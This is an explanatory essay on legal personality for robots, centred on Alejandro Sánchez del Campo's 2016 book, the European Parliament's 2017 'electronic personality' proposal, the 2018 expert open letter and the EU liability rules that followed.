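# Alejandro Sánchez del Campo on legal personality for robots

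## Legal personality and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal

The Spanish lawyer Alejandro Sánchez del Campo Redonet wrote *Reflexiones de un replicante legal* ("Reflections of a Legal Replicant"), a short book on the legal problems of robotics that Aranzadi published in 2016. López Jiménez (2019) reviewed it for a Mexican journal in *Recensión. Reflexiones de un replicante legal*. The book's second chapter asks whether an autonomous robot should be a legal person, a question the European Parliament raised in a resolution a few months later.

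### What it means to be a person in law

Legal personality is the legal capacity to hold rights and duties, own assets, and sue or be sued. The law calls a human being a natural person. A legal person is a non-human entity, such as a company or a foundation, to which the law gives legal personality. When a company borrows money, for example, the company is the debtor, so the lender can pursue the company's own assets but usually not the shareholders' houses.

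Legal persons can differ in how many rights they have. *Personalidad electrónica de 'robots inteligentes' como técnica para la reparación de daños* (Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera, 2024) quotes the Chilean jurist Fernando Fueyo, who distinguishes personality, the aptitude to hold rights and duties at all, from capacity, the measure of that aptitude. A company, for example, has plenty of capacity in matters of property but none in matters of marriage or voting. A legislature could in principle create a legal person with a single duty and some money to meet it.

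Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives every human being the right to recognition as a person before the law. But a legal person need not be human or have human rights. Companies, for example, are legal persons.

Human beings have also been denied legal capacity. Rojo Gallego-Burín (2020) recounts in *Los fundamentos históricos del sistema jurídico versus la personalidad electrónica* that the law in ancient Rome gave none to slaves, although they were human beings with reason and will. Full capacity required being free, a Roman citizen and the head of a family, while some entities that were not human could hold rights. (Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera point out that Roman jurists still called slaves *personae*, because the word then simply meant human beings; its technical sense is mostly a product of the nineteenth century.) Rojo Gallego-Burín discusses slaves because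 the law had to deal with the damage they caused. The victim had a claim against the owner, who could either pay or hand over the slave. The law is in roughly the same position with robots, since somebody other than the one who acted has to answer for the act.

Lawyers have never agreed on what a legal person is. Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera review the main theories. For Savigny, the German jurist who shaped the modern concept, only human beings are true subjects of law, and a legal person is a fiction that the law uses for practical purposes. Gierke thought that a group has a will separate from its members' wills. Ihering started from the interests that a group of people can share, and Hauriou from an institution that unites people around a purpose. The fiction theory seems to leave the most room for robots, since a legislature that can invent one kind of person can presumably invent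 another. The rival theories all base the legal person on a group of human beings. Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera think that legal persons deserve the name only by analogy with human beings, and that no reasonable analogy extends to machines. Their argument concerns what the law ought to recognise, and does not show that a legislature could not recognise robots as persons.

### The problem that Parliament saw

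The proposal came from Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee approved her report in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The full Parliament adopted it, with amendments, on 16 February as a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Most of the text covers other subjects, including drones, care robots, jobs and a code of ethics for engineers. Electronic personality appears under civil liability, the duty to compensate people for damage, which members chose to address first.

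Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control. It added that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature", so its argument does not depend on robots being conscious. Parliament worried that the more autonomous robots become, the harder it is to regard them as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user.

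Parliament concluded that existing law would not cover the damage from a new generation of robots that learn from their own "variable experience" and so behave, to some degree, unpredictably. For example (the example is not Parliament's), a delivery robot might learn over a year on city pavements to cut corners, and then knock somebody over. The victim could try to show that a particular human being should have foreseen and prevented the accident, but perhaps nobody could have. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, the victim would have to prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but the robot may have had no defect when it left the factory. Parliament saw a similar gap in contract law, where machines might choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude the deal.

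The gap is smaller than the conclusion suggests, as the resolution's own text shows. Parliament acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could already be strictly liable for what a robot does, meaning that they must pay whether or not anyone proves fault. It also noted that strict liability requires proof only of the damage and of a causal link between the robot's harmful functioning and that damage. Unpredictable learning prevents neither proof. The victim on the pavement can show that the robot hit them, however it came to do so. Learning robots therefore seriously complicate claims that depend on foresight, and perhaps claims that depend on a defect, but a legislature can close much of the gap by naming a human being or a company who must pay.

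The proposal also had a more practical motive. Rius reports in *Europa, dividida sobre los derechos de los robots*, an April 2018 article in the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia*, that insurers lobbied members during the two years of work on the text. They said that deciding whether the manufacturer, the software supplier or the user was liable would be so complicated that victims would wait a long time for their money. Many people came to accept that victims care more about quick compensation than about who was at fault. If the robot itself were liable, nobody would need to investigate further.

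For the time being, though, Parliament wanted responsibility to "lie with a human and not a robot". It suggested dividing this responsibility according to the instructions people had given the robot and the robot's degree of autonomy, so that the longer someone had trained a robot, the more responsible they would be.

### The options in paragraph 59

Paragraph 59 is a request to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts EU legislation. Parliament asked it to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when assessing the impact of a future law, and gave six examples:

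- (a) compulsory insurance for those categories of robots that need it, with producers or owners taking out cover much as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund, which would pay where no insurance covered the damage but would also serve other purposes;
- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to the fund, or who joins with others in insuring against the damage;
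- (d) a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, with either a single fee when a robot enters the market or regular payments over its lifetime;
- (e) an individual registration number in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the contributors, and the limits of liability for damage to property;
- (f) a specific legal status for robots "in the long run", which would make some of them electronic persons.

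Insurance, funds, limited liability and registration all work without creating a new kind of person. Together they come fairly close to what electronic personality promises, which is a known pot of money to pay victims and a cap on what the contributors can lose. The cap could not have applied to every kind of harm, because elsewhere in the resolution Parliament insisted that, except for damage to property, a victim should not recover less merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm. Option (f) would make the robot itself owe the compensation. Parliament did not say where the robot's money would come from, but the funds in (d) and (e) are the obvious candidates.

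The wording of (f) is narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots", not robots in general, and describes them as electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It lists no rights to accompany that duty. In a second, looser part, Parliament spoke of "possibly" applying electronic personality where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal with third parties independently, which could cover contracts as well as accidents.

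The proposal probably would not have covered a chatbot without a body, because Parliament's criteria for a smart robot included at least a minor physical support. The criteria made the ability to learn from experience optional, although the case for new liability rules rested largely on that ability.

Delvaux described the idea in equally modest terms in *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), an interview published by the European Parliament's press service. She spoke of a limited electronic personality, at least for cases where somebody needs compensation, on the same principle as for companies. She said that a robot is not a human being and never will be. In the English version, which EU Reporter carried, she added that "it is not for tomorrow", and that the pressing need was a legal framework for robots already on the market or due within ten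 to fifteen years.

The resolution created no law. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can ask the Commission for a legislative proposal but cannot table one itself. The resolution asked for a proposal on the legal questions that robotics and AI raise, and listed electronic personality only as one of the options for the Commission to study in preparing it. Accounts of the vote often got this wrong. Genethique's *Delvaux report adopted* (2017), on a bioethics news site, reported that members had voted to create a legal identity for robots, and Rojo Gallego-Burín at one point attributes the proposal to the Commission.

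### The votes

Parliament's own publications disagree about the final count. Its press release that day, titled *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017) in Estonian, gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The German broadcaster DW reported the same votes for and against, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives all three figures. But *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary in Parliament's database of procedures, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The first count has more support, although the news reports may have copied the press release. The difference matters little, because on either count about 76 per cent of those who voted for or against were in favour.

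Electronic personality was far more contentious. Rius reports that 285 members voted against the paragraph. Genethique's article gives the same number of votes against the whole report, with 313 in favour and 20 abstentions. That result matches neither of Parliament's counts for the report, and Genethique most likely mistook the vote on personality for the final one. If so, option (f) survived by 28 votes. The official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), are consistent with this explanation. They list separate roll calls on particular passages before the vote on the whole text, including one on two identical deletion amendments, listed after paragraph 44 and before the annex. A vote on paragraph 59 would appear there, so the match is plausible but unproven.

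### What became of the idea

The Commission did not have to follow Parliament's recommendations, but had to give reasons if it declined. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, called the report crucial in the debate before the vote and pointed to Sparc, an existing robotics partnership between public bodies and industry that was also looking into ethics and law. The Commission later sent a formal reply, which Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work, lists as SP(2017)310. No proposal for electronic personality followed.

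In April 2018, a large group of experts wrote an open letter urging the Commission to drop the idea, and Delvaux answered in a press release. According to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had asked the Commission to analyse the consequences and the legal questions.

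Parliament then moved away from the idea. Its resolution of 20 October 2020 on a civil liability regime for artificial intelligence stated that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. Returning to the problem of 2017, Parliament reasoned that an AI system may technically cause harm, but that the harm is nearly always the result of somebody building, deploying or interfering with the system. It conceded that tracing a harmful act to a specific human input might be very difficult or even impossible. It therefore proposed holding accountable the people along the chain who create, maintain or control the risk, which does not require anyone to find the particular decision that went wrong.

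In *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), Pérez Escolar writes that EU law has ruled out legal personality for AI for now, and that the idea had only a very minor place in EU texts. Pérez Escolar opposes the idea but thinks it is still worth arguing against, because rapid progress in robotics could soon revive it.

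## What Sánchez del Campo has argued about the legal status of robots

Sánchez del Campo's book appeared before Parliament voted, so he could not have discussed the final resolution in it. *Regulación legal de la robótica y la inteligencia artificial* (Santos González, 2017) dates Delvaux's draft report to 31 May 2016, so he may have known of the proposal in draft. Searches turned up no later article, blog post, talk or interview in which he discusses the resolution or the 2018 open letter.

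The book has 153 pages and fifteen chapters, on subjects as varied as chess computers and the legal consequences of time travel. In the second chapter, Sánchez del Campo discusses the personality of robots, the possibility of giving them rights, and liability for the damage they cause. López Jiménez, who summarises the chapter, does not report whether Sánchez del Campo supports or opposes legal personality for robots, and mentions no comparison between robots and companies. He does report Sánchez del Campo's views on some related questions, including whether robots could marry and how a legislature should prepare for robots.

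### Rights for robots and laws against cruelty to animals

Sánchez del Campo discusses giving rights to robots alongside the laws that protect animals from cruelty. These laws limit what people, including owners, may do to an animal, but they don't allow the animal to own property or sue. A robot could have the same kind of protection without being a legal person, or be a legal person without that protection, as the electronic persons of paragraph 59(f) would have been.

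López Jiménez does not say how far Sánchez del Campo takes the comparison. Santos González, who coordinates the legal department of Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute, examines it using a Spanish animal-protection law of November 2003. She finds three reasons behind the law. Genetic research has undermined the old arguments for setting humans apart from animals. Research on animals' senses and cognition has left no doubt that they can feel things like fear, pain and happiness. And it is hard to separate protecting animals from protecting human interests.

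Robots share no genes with us and, according to Santos González, cannot at present have natural feelings, so only the reason based on human interests carries over to them. She expects this reason to grow stronger as robots spread, because people will become attached to machines that move by themselves, look like us and keep us company, and will want to protect them.

People's attachment to robots is a reason for some rules, but a fairly weak one for rights. If a stranger smashes a care robot, the owner can already claim compensation for damaged property. A cruelty law would add protection mainly where the owner does the damage, and Santos González does ask whether people would tolerate that, and whether an owner should keep the right to unplug an intelligent robot. Attachment is also an unreliable basis for rights because manufacturers can design robots to produce it. According to López Jiménez's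 account of the book's chapter on social robots, Denmark's Council of Ethics has asked whether it is acceptable to design robots so that certain people believe the robots have feelings. If attachment were enough for legal protection, a company could obtain that protection for its product by designing it to look sad.

### Marriage between humans and robots

The clearest position that López Jiménez reports comes from the tenth chapter, on love and sex. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, had argued that the law should allow humans to marry robots because people have the right to choose whom they marry. Sánchez del Campo thinks this is too extreme. He sees no sense in considering marital or sexual rights of any kind, given robots' current autonomy and ability to learn and, importantly, their lack of consciousness.

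Marchant argues from the freedom of the human partner, whereas Sánchez del Campo answers with facts about the robot. His answer works only if marriage needs two willing parties, and the freedom to marry has always been limited to marrying someone who agrees. Under article 45 of the Spanish Civil Code, there is no marriage without consent, and a robot that plays back the words of a vow has not consented if it has no mind.

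But consciousness alone can't be enough for a right to marry. A horse is presumably conscious and can't marry. A spouse has to understand roughly what marriage involves and decide to enter it, which may be why Sánchez del Campo also mentions autonomy and learning. On this reading, a robot would need all three to have a right to marry.

He limited the argument to robots as they were when he wrote. Elsewhere in the book he gives the example of Pepper, a robot that the telecoms operator SoftBank placed in its Tokyo shops and intended as an emotional companion. Autonomy and learning ability are matters of degree, and both have increased since 2016, so anyone using the argument today has to rely more on consciousness and show that the machines in question lack it. A robot's own statements would not settle whether it is conscious. Santos González cites a 2006 British government study that predicted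 robots would demand the same rights as humans within fifty years, but a programmer could already make a robot do so. She also remarks, in discussing criminal trials, that having feelings is different from simulating them.

Somebody who rejects robot marriage can either accept or reject electronic personality for compensation without contradiction. Marriage carries duties such as mutual support, so a robot would have to be some kind of legal person to be a spouse in law. But a legal person need not be able to marry, as companies show.

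A robot's lack of consciousness matters a great deal for some legal purposes, such as punishment, but hardly at all for compensation. Santos González argues that punishing a robot is pointless because the robot does not suffer from the penalty. But a person with a broken leg needs money for treatment, and the money can pay for it whether or not the payer minds losing it. Sánchez del Campo's objection to marital rights is therefore a good objection to any status that treats robots as beings with lives of their own, but it does not count against the more modest proposal for paying victims.

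The lack of rights also doesn't mean that people may do whatever they like with robots. The book's chapter on criminal law discusses a question that the law professor Ryan Calo raised at Berkeley, whether it would be ethical to give childlike robots to paedophiles if doing so could end abuse. The answer depends on the effect on real children. A legislature could ban such robots, or permit them under supervision, without deciding their legal status.

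### Liability and the test zones

López Jiménez says that Sánchez del Campo analyses liability in detail, but reports only one of his conclusions, a practical one. Sánchez del Campo thinks the best course would be to set up *zonas francas*, or free zones, where developers could test robots in fully real settings without breaking the law or asking the local authorities for special permits. In this he follows Erica Palmerini, an Italian jurist who worked on a European research project on robotics law, and takes Japan and South Korea as examples. According to Santos González, Japan's government approved such zones, known as *Tokku*, in 2004.

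The Spanish term usually means a customs area, where traders can store goods without paying import duty. A robot zone would relax rules on testing in a similar way. The developer of the delivery robot that learns to cut corners on the pavement might ordinarily need permission from each town, and might find that the traffic rules have no category for such a machine. To create a zone, the legislature would mark out some streets, list the rules that do not apply there, and set conditions such as a maximum speed. The developer could then run the robot among ordinary pedestrians for a year and see what it learns.

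A legislature would benefit most from finding out how often nobody can trace an accident to a human being. Santos González writes that responsibility becomes diluted as robots grow more autonomous, because the programmer, manufacturer, operator, buyer, owner and user are all involved. Yet she also expects that most cases can be traced to a particular manufacturer, owner or user. Both could be true, but the case for a new kind of legal person depends on how common the exceptions are, and lawyers can't work that out by reasoning alone. A zone with a few hundred accidents, most of them presumably minor, would give a first estimate.

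To get that estimate, investigators would need good records. Santos González proposes a public register of intelligent robots, though for a different purpose. Each entry would include the robot's manufacturer, owner, software version, insurance and history of conduct, along with an encrypted copy of the source code for use after an accident. She also mentions a "black box" to record what a robot does. With such records from a test zone, an investigator could compare the delivery robot's behaviour before and after a software update, or before and after a new owner began to train it. Parliament's idea of tying a trainer's responsibility to the length of the training would be unworkable without records of this kind.

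The book's section on driverless cars includes a familiar hard case that does not involve learning, in which a car must either sacrifice its only occupant or hit a school bus full of children. If engineers have decided in advance which lives the car should put first, the harm follows from a human decision, and treating the car as the responsible party would only obscure who made it.

The zones would also produce data for insurers, who to set sensible premiums need a rough idea of how often accidents happen and how much they cost. The data would need careful interpretation, because serious accidents may be too rare to show up in a small zone, and companies will probably supervise their robots more closely during a trial than after the robots are widely sold.

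A more awkward difficulty is liability, which remains even when tests need no permit. Pedestrians in the zone can still be injured, so the legislature has to decide who pays before it has learned anything from the tests. The obvious solution is to make whoever runs the test strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. If that worked well in the zone, there would be a decent case for trying it outside.

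Pedestrians have not agreed to take part either. Santos González believes that public spaces should be for people, and that robots should move around in them without human control only under specific rules. She would give each robot a permit that states where it may go and that its owner must renew periodically. Sánchez del Campo's zones do away with special permits, but the two proposals could be used in sequence, with robots learning inside a zone and those with a good record then receiving permits to leave it. Parliament's 2017 resolution also favoured testing in real conditions, and asked the Commission for common criteria for choosing test areas.

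The proposal suggests that Sánchez del Campo wanted experience before legislation, at least on liability. It is compatible with creating electronic personality later, but less compatible with creating it immediately, because the legislature would then be assuming what the zones were meant to test.

### RoboLaw and advice for legislators

The book's later chapters on regulation are based on the view that technology always develops faster than the law. López Jiménez gives the example of the first Ford cars on American roads, when no legislator could have imagined that cars would one day drive themselves. In the twelfth chapter, which offers recommendations to legislators, Sánchez del Campo examines RoboLaw, the European Union research project on which Palmerini worked. RoboLaw's researchers studied the ethical and legal questions raised by robots and wrote guidance for European and national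 regulators. Their report covers subjects including driverless cars, surgical robots and the enhancement of the human body.

Considering robots by type makes a single legal status look less attractive. A driverless car has an owner, who can insure it much as owners insure cars now. A surgical robot works in a hospital, which is already responsible for much of what happens in its operating theatres. The wearer of a robotic limb is already a natural person, and it would be very odd for the limb to have a separate legal personality. Santos González similarly says that people with robotic implants should stay outside any special status for robots. None of this rules out electronic personality for other robots, but its supporters would have to say which ones need it and why the ordinary arrangements fail for them.

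Sánchez del Campo also called for more open forums in which experts offer views and suggestions for legislators to consider. According to López Jiménez, the next chapter, on the legal profession, similarly advises lawyers to get out of the strictly legal world and meet engineers, doctors, philosophers and economists. The legal status of robots is a good subject for such a forum because lawyers can't answer all the questions it raises by themselves. Whether anyone could have foreseen what a learning robot did is largely a question for engineers. Economists and insurers know more about what a compensation fund would cost, although insurers also have money at stake. Legislators would still decide who should bear the loss.

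Sánchez del Campo wanted legislators to hear from experts before they wrote the rules, but the experts who signed the 2018 open letter gave their advice more than a year after Parliament had voted.

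## Are robots enough like companies to be legal persons?

A company has no mind, yet nobody thinks this should stop it from owning factories. So anyone who rejects legal personality for robots because they aren't conscious has to explain why the same objection doesn't rule out legal personality for companies. Supporters of electronic personality used the comparison early on. The Politico article *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) quotes the Milan corporate lawyer Stefania Lucchetti. She thought that making the manufacturer or owner liable would stop working once machines were fully autonomous, and that the EU should give robots some sort of legal personality "like companies have".

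The law makes companies persons because doing so is useful. The argument for extending this to robots is good because supporters only have to show that doing so would be useful too.

### How companies work as persons

Pérez Escolar links the benefits of legal personality closely to separate assets, meaning property that belongs to the legal person and not to its members, and from which it pays its debts. If ten people each put 5,000 euros into a company that opens a bakery, the company itself owns the 50,000 euros, signs the lease and buys the ovens. If the bakery closes with debts of 80,000 euros, the creditors share whatever remains, and each investor loses at most 5,000 euros, a cap known as limited liability. The separation also protects the company, because an investor's private creditors can go after that investor's shares but can't seize the company's ovens.

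Banks and suppliers accept limited liability because they can look the company up in a register, read its accounts, and ask for a guarantee if they don't like what they find. A cyclist hit by the bakery's van has had no chance to do any of this, which is one reason the law requires vehicle owners to carry insurance. Parliament had people like the cyclist in mind when it raised electronic personality, so the proposal borrows from company law for the kind of case that company law handles least well.

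A company also needs human beings to act for it. Its directors make the decisions and may be personally liable for their own wrongdoing. If a company serves as a director of another company, Spanish law requires it to name a human being to carry out the role. When people abuse a company as a shield, Spanish courts can "lift the veil" by disregarding its separate legal personality and holding the people behind it liable.

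A legal person doesn't need members, though. In 2022 Spain gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon on its south-east coast, and in 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld the law, with five judges dissenting. Pérez Escolar thinks the law was a mistake, because environmental law already had the same aim and legal personality should remain an exception, justified only by a real need. The court relied on the constitutional duty to protect the environment, so its ruling doesn't settle whether robots can be legal persons, but it does make it harder to argue that a legal person must consist of a group of people. People still speak for the lagoon, including a committee of representatives.

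### What a robot would need

A robot begins with no money. Its maker or owner could give it some, or the robot could earn it. Delcker reports that some supporters imagined the robot paying for compulsory insurance from the wealth it accumulated. That might work for a robot that does paid work, but a robot that helps one elderly person at home may never earn anything.

A robot would also need an entry in a register, so that a victim could find out which robot caused the damage and what it owns. This is harder for software than for companies. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Gizmodo that intelligent machines can be mass-produced and copied. His concern was voting rights, but debts raise the same problem. If a developer runs a thousand copies of a program, the law must treat them as either one debtor or a thousand. If they are a thousand debtors, each victim could collect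 from only a thousandth of the money.

Finally, somebody has to receive the claim, hire a lawyer and decide whether to settle. Mady Delvaux, who drafted Parliament's report, told Politico that a robot would remain a machine with a human being behind it. This makes robots more like companies, but it also raises the question of why that person or their employer shouldn't be liable instead of the robot.

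Two Spanish proposals look for a better model than the company. Pablo Ruiz Osuna's 2025 book argues for a third category of person, according to Sierra Noguero's review (2025), *Pablo Ruiz Osuna, La personalidad jurídica de los autómatas inteligentes*. Ruiz Osuna compares intelligent robots with human beings, companies and animals, and finds that none fits completely. Liability insurance would make up for a robot's lack of assets. His draft law would give robots rights to well-being, to make contracts and to own property, but no family rights. He intends it for future machines that have strong AI and can feel, and repeatedly says that they don't exist yet.

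The proposal would protect machines that can feel and compensate the people they harm. The insurance would cover that compensation whether or not the machines felt anything. The comparison with companies supports only the argument for compensation, since nobody gives a company rights for the sake of its well-being.

Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla (2024), in *Humanize or personify?*, suggests using foundations as the model instead. A foundation consists of assets that serve a purpose and has no members, so it resembles a robot more than a company does. He agrees that robots are things at present, but thinks they could have this kind of personality in the near future, to deal with liability. Pérez Escolar replies, in the law journal *InDret*, that the Spanish Constitution allows foundations only for purposes of general interest, while businesses create AI to make money. For Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla,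 a fund to compensate victims serves the general interest. She answers that almost anything would pass such a loose test.

Her objection is convincing for Spain but doesn't apply to countries that allow foundations for private purposes, such as Austria. A more general difficulty is that a foundation could hold money for victims without the robot being a person. The foundation would be the legal person, human trustees would run it, and the robot would be one of the machines whose accidents it covers. This is roughly the compensation fund that Parliament listed separately from electronic personality.

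### The 2018 open letter

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote the letter to the European Commission. She said in her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018), that she had modelled it on one by Elon Musk. When Politico saw the letter in April 2018, 156 experts from 14 countries had signed it. By 8 June there were 257 signatories, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), where one of them summarised the letter.

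In the full text, which appears in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories accept that Europe needs rules for robotics. They object only to electronic personality, which they think Parliament justified by wrongly claiming that nobody could prove liability for the damage. They then reject three legal models for a robot's status.

They first argue that a robot with the status of a natural person would have human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that this is circular, since it amounts to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. The Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina made a similar point in February 2025 at Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences. In *¿Pueden ser personas los sistemas inteligentes?*,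 Cortina Orts (2026) calls the letter's reasons debatable, especially this one. She argues that if robots really were persons, we would have to extend the lists of rights to persons who are not human.

Cortina Orts opposes electronic personality and is glad that the proposal failed, because she thinks that only beings who can set their own ends and act on moral laws are autonomous. She warns that calling robots autonomous diverts responsibility for what they do from the human beings to whom it really belongs. But both she and the signatories move too quickly from personality to human rights, since a company is a legal person and has no right to dignity. Her complaint about the name is stronger. If Parliament had asked for a "registered robot fund", probably few people would have thought of human rights.

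Pérez Escolar gives a better reason to worry about rights, which is that a limited legal status may expand. Spain made companies criminally liable in 2010, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a hospital's reputation deserved protection. A legislature could give robots one duty and no rights, but courts might later add rights or further duties.

The signatories reject the company model, arguing that a legal person has human beings behind it to represent and direct it, and that a robot has none. Pérez García (2026) defends the claim about legal persons at length in a *Universitas* article also called *Personalidad jurídica e inteligencia artificial*. He argues that although companies can own other companies, the chain must end in human beings, and that when companies own each other in a circle, only the human shareholders count. This doesn't quite work, because a closed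 circle might have no human shareholders. Human beings would still have to run the companies, though.

The law could give a robot a human representative, as Spain did for the lagoon, so the company model isn't impossible. But the signatories also reject the trust, an English arrangement in which a trustee manages property for somebody else's benefit. They find trusts too complex, and object that the trustee, a human being, would still be ultimately responsible. So they reject the company model because a robot has no human being behind it, and the trust partly because there would be one. These objections are compatible only if the underlying complaint is that legal personality is redundant. If a human being is in charge of the robot, the law can hold that person liable, and if nobody is in charge, nobody can represent it.

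The signatories also accused Parliament of "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", and of a picture of robots distorted by science fiction. This criticism was reasonable in 2018. Delcker wrote then that the best systems could each do one narrow task, such as playing Go, and Cortina Orts agrees that people overrated robots. The criticism is now out of date for software, because the AI agents of 2026, usually built on large language models, can plan and carry out long and varied tasks with little supervision. Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma*, questions whether the division between persons and things is still sufficient for civil liability now that such agents exist. Robots that do physical work, such as lifting a frail person out of bed, have probably advanced less.

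However, a more capable program isn't more likely to pay what it owes. It can do more kinds of damage, and may do so unpredictably, which makes it more important that somebody pays. But as Pérez García observes, a program will pay only if a court orders it to, its design allows payment and its account holds enough money. Animals can be unpredictable too. The robot ethicist Kate Darling told Gizmodo that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, and we don't hold the cat legally responsible for them. The signatories were therefore right about liability, for a reason that doesn't depend on how capable robots are.

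The best-known objection is that makers would escape liability. The letter doesn't raise it, but Nevejans told Politico that legal personality would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who also signed the letter, called Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to get out of their responsibility. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had warned in 2017 of an "unacceptable moral hazard", because people who no longer face liability have less reason to prevent harm. Pérez Escolar, who quotes the committee, shares the concern. The committee also rejected the comparison with companies because, it said, a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. That is true of a company's decisions, but often no natural person is responsible for its debts, so when a limited company goes bankrupt, its creditors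 may lose their money.

Pérez García adds that a software person would give those responsible a second layer of protection, since the program would shield the company and the company its shareholders. He also argues that if a court holds the program liable, the people who launched it escape liability, and if the court holds those people liable, the program's personality has served no purpose. But a legislature could make both the robot and its maker liable, just as a company and its director can both be liable for the same wrong. Whether the robot's personality would then serve any purpose depends on the money available for compensation.

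Delvaux replied that the signatories had read only part of her report. According to Hansens's article for Agence Europe, she personally preferred to place liability on whoever was best able to prevent the risk, an approach the report also included.

### A care robot with 30,000 euros

Suppose a care robot in a nursing home learns to lift residents more quickly, drops one of them and causes 100,000 euros of damage, mostly in medical costs. The robot is an electronic person with 30,000 euros, which its maker paid in. The table shows how much the resident receives and from whom.

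| Who is liable | Robot pays | Insurer pays | Maker pays | Resident goes without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the robot, without insurance | €30,000 | €0 | €0 | €70,000 |
| Only the robot, with cover of €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Only the robot, with cover of €50,000 | €30,000 | €50,000 | €0 | €20,000 |
| The robot and, strictly, its maker | €30,000 | €0 | €70,000 | €0 |

If only the robot is liable, the resident is in the cyclist's position and loses 70,000 euros. A court might lift the veil and make the maker pay, but the resident would probably have to prove abuse, and the new status was meant to spare victims long disputes. Compulsory insurance solves the problem if the cover is high enough. But the nursing home could buy the same policy in its own name, and the resident would receive the same 100,000 euros without the robot being a person.

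With the maker also strictly liable, the resident could claim the full 100,000 euros from the maker, which could then recover 30,000 from the robot. Since the maker had provided the robot's money, it would only be getting its own money back.

The robot's separate assets do help if the maker goes bankrupt before it pays the resident. The maker's other creditors can't claim the robot's 30,000 euros, so the resident gets at least that much. This is the best argument for electronic personality that the comparison with companies provides. But an insurance policy or a compensation fund would also survive the bankruptcy, and could pay more.

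The example also illustrates moral hazard. Suppose the maker knew that a 40,000-euro sensor would prevent the accident. If it can lose only the 30,000 euros in the robot's account, it saves 10,000 euros by leaving the sensor out. If it has to cover the whole loss, leaving the sensor out costs it 60,000 euros more than fitting it. An insurer that knew about the danger could restore some of the incentive to fit the sensor by charging more for robots without one.

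### How EU law deals with the damage

The EU chose to extend the liability of businesses. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Pérez Escolar stresses that machine learning doesn't excuse the manufacturer, which remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from updates or learning under its control. So the maker of the care robot couldn't defend itself merely by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

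The resident would still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but would have more help than before. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the resident shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the resident can claim the full amount from any one of them.

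The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the relevant time. This defence could matter a great deal for robots that learn, although member states may remove it under certain conditions.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Robots already in use by then remain under the old directive of 1985.

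The second part of the plan, an AI Liability Directive that the Commission had also proposed in September 2022, failed. It would have made it easier to prove claims that depend on somebody's fault, for example against a nursing home that used a robot carelessly. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year, although Pérez Escolar, writing in early 2025, described the proposal as stalled but not abandoned. National law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

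DERPRIA (2025), a research project at the University of Cádiz, concluded that Spanish law doesn't need legal personality for robots for now, but that its civil liability rules do need updating. Under the current rules, the resident in the care robot example might have to bear the whole 100,000 euros if the product had no defect and the nursing home did nothing wrong. A robot with 30,000 euros of its own would be better than nothing, but making the nursing home strictly liable and requiring it to carry insurance would be better still.
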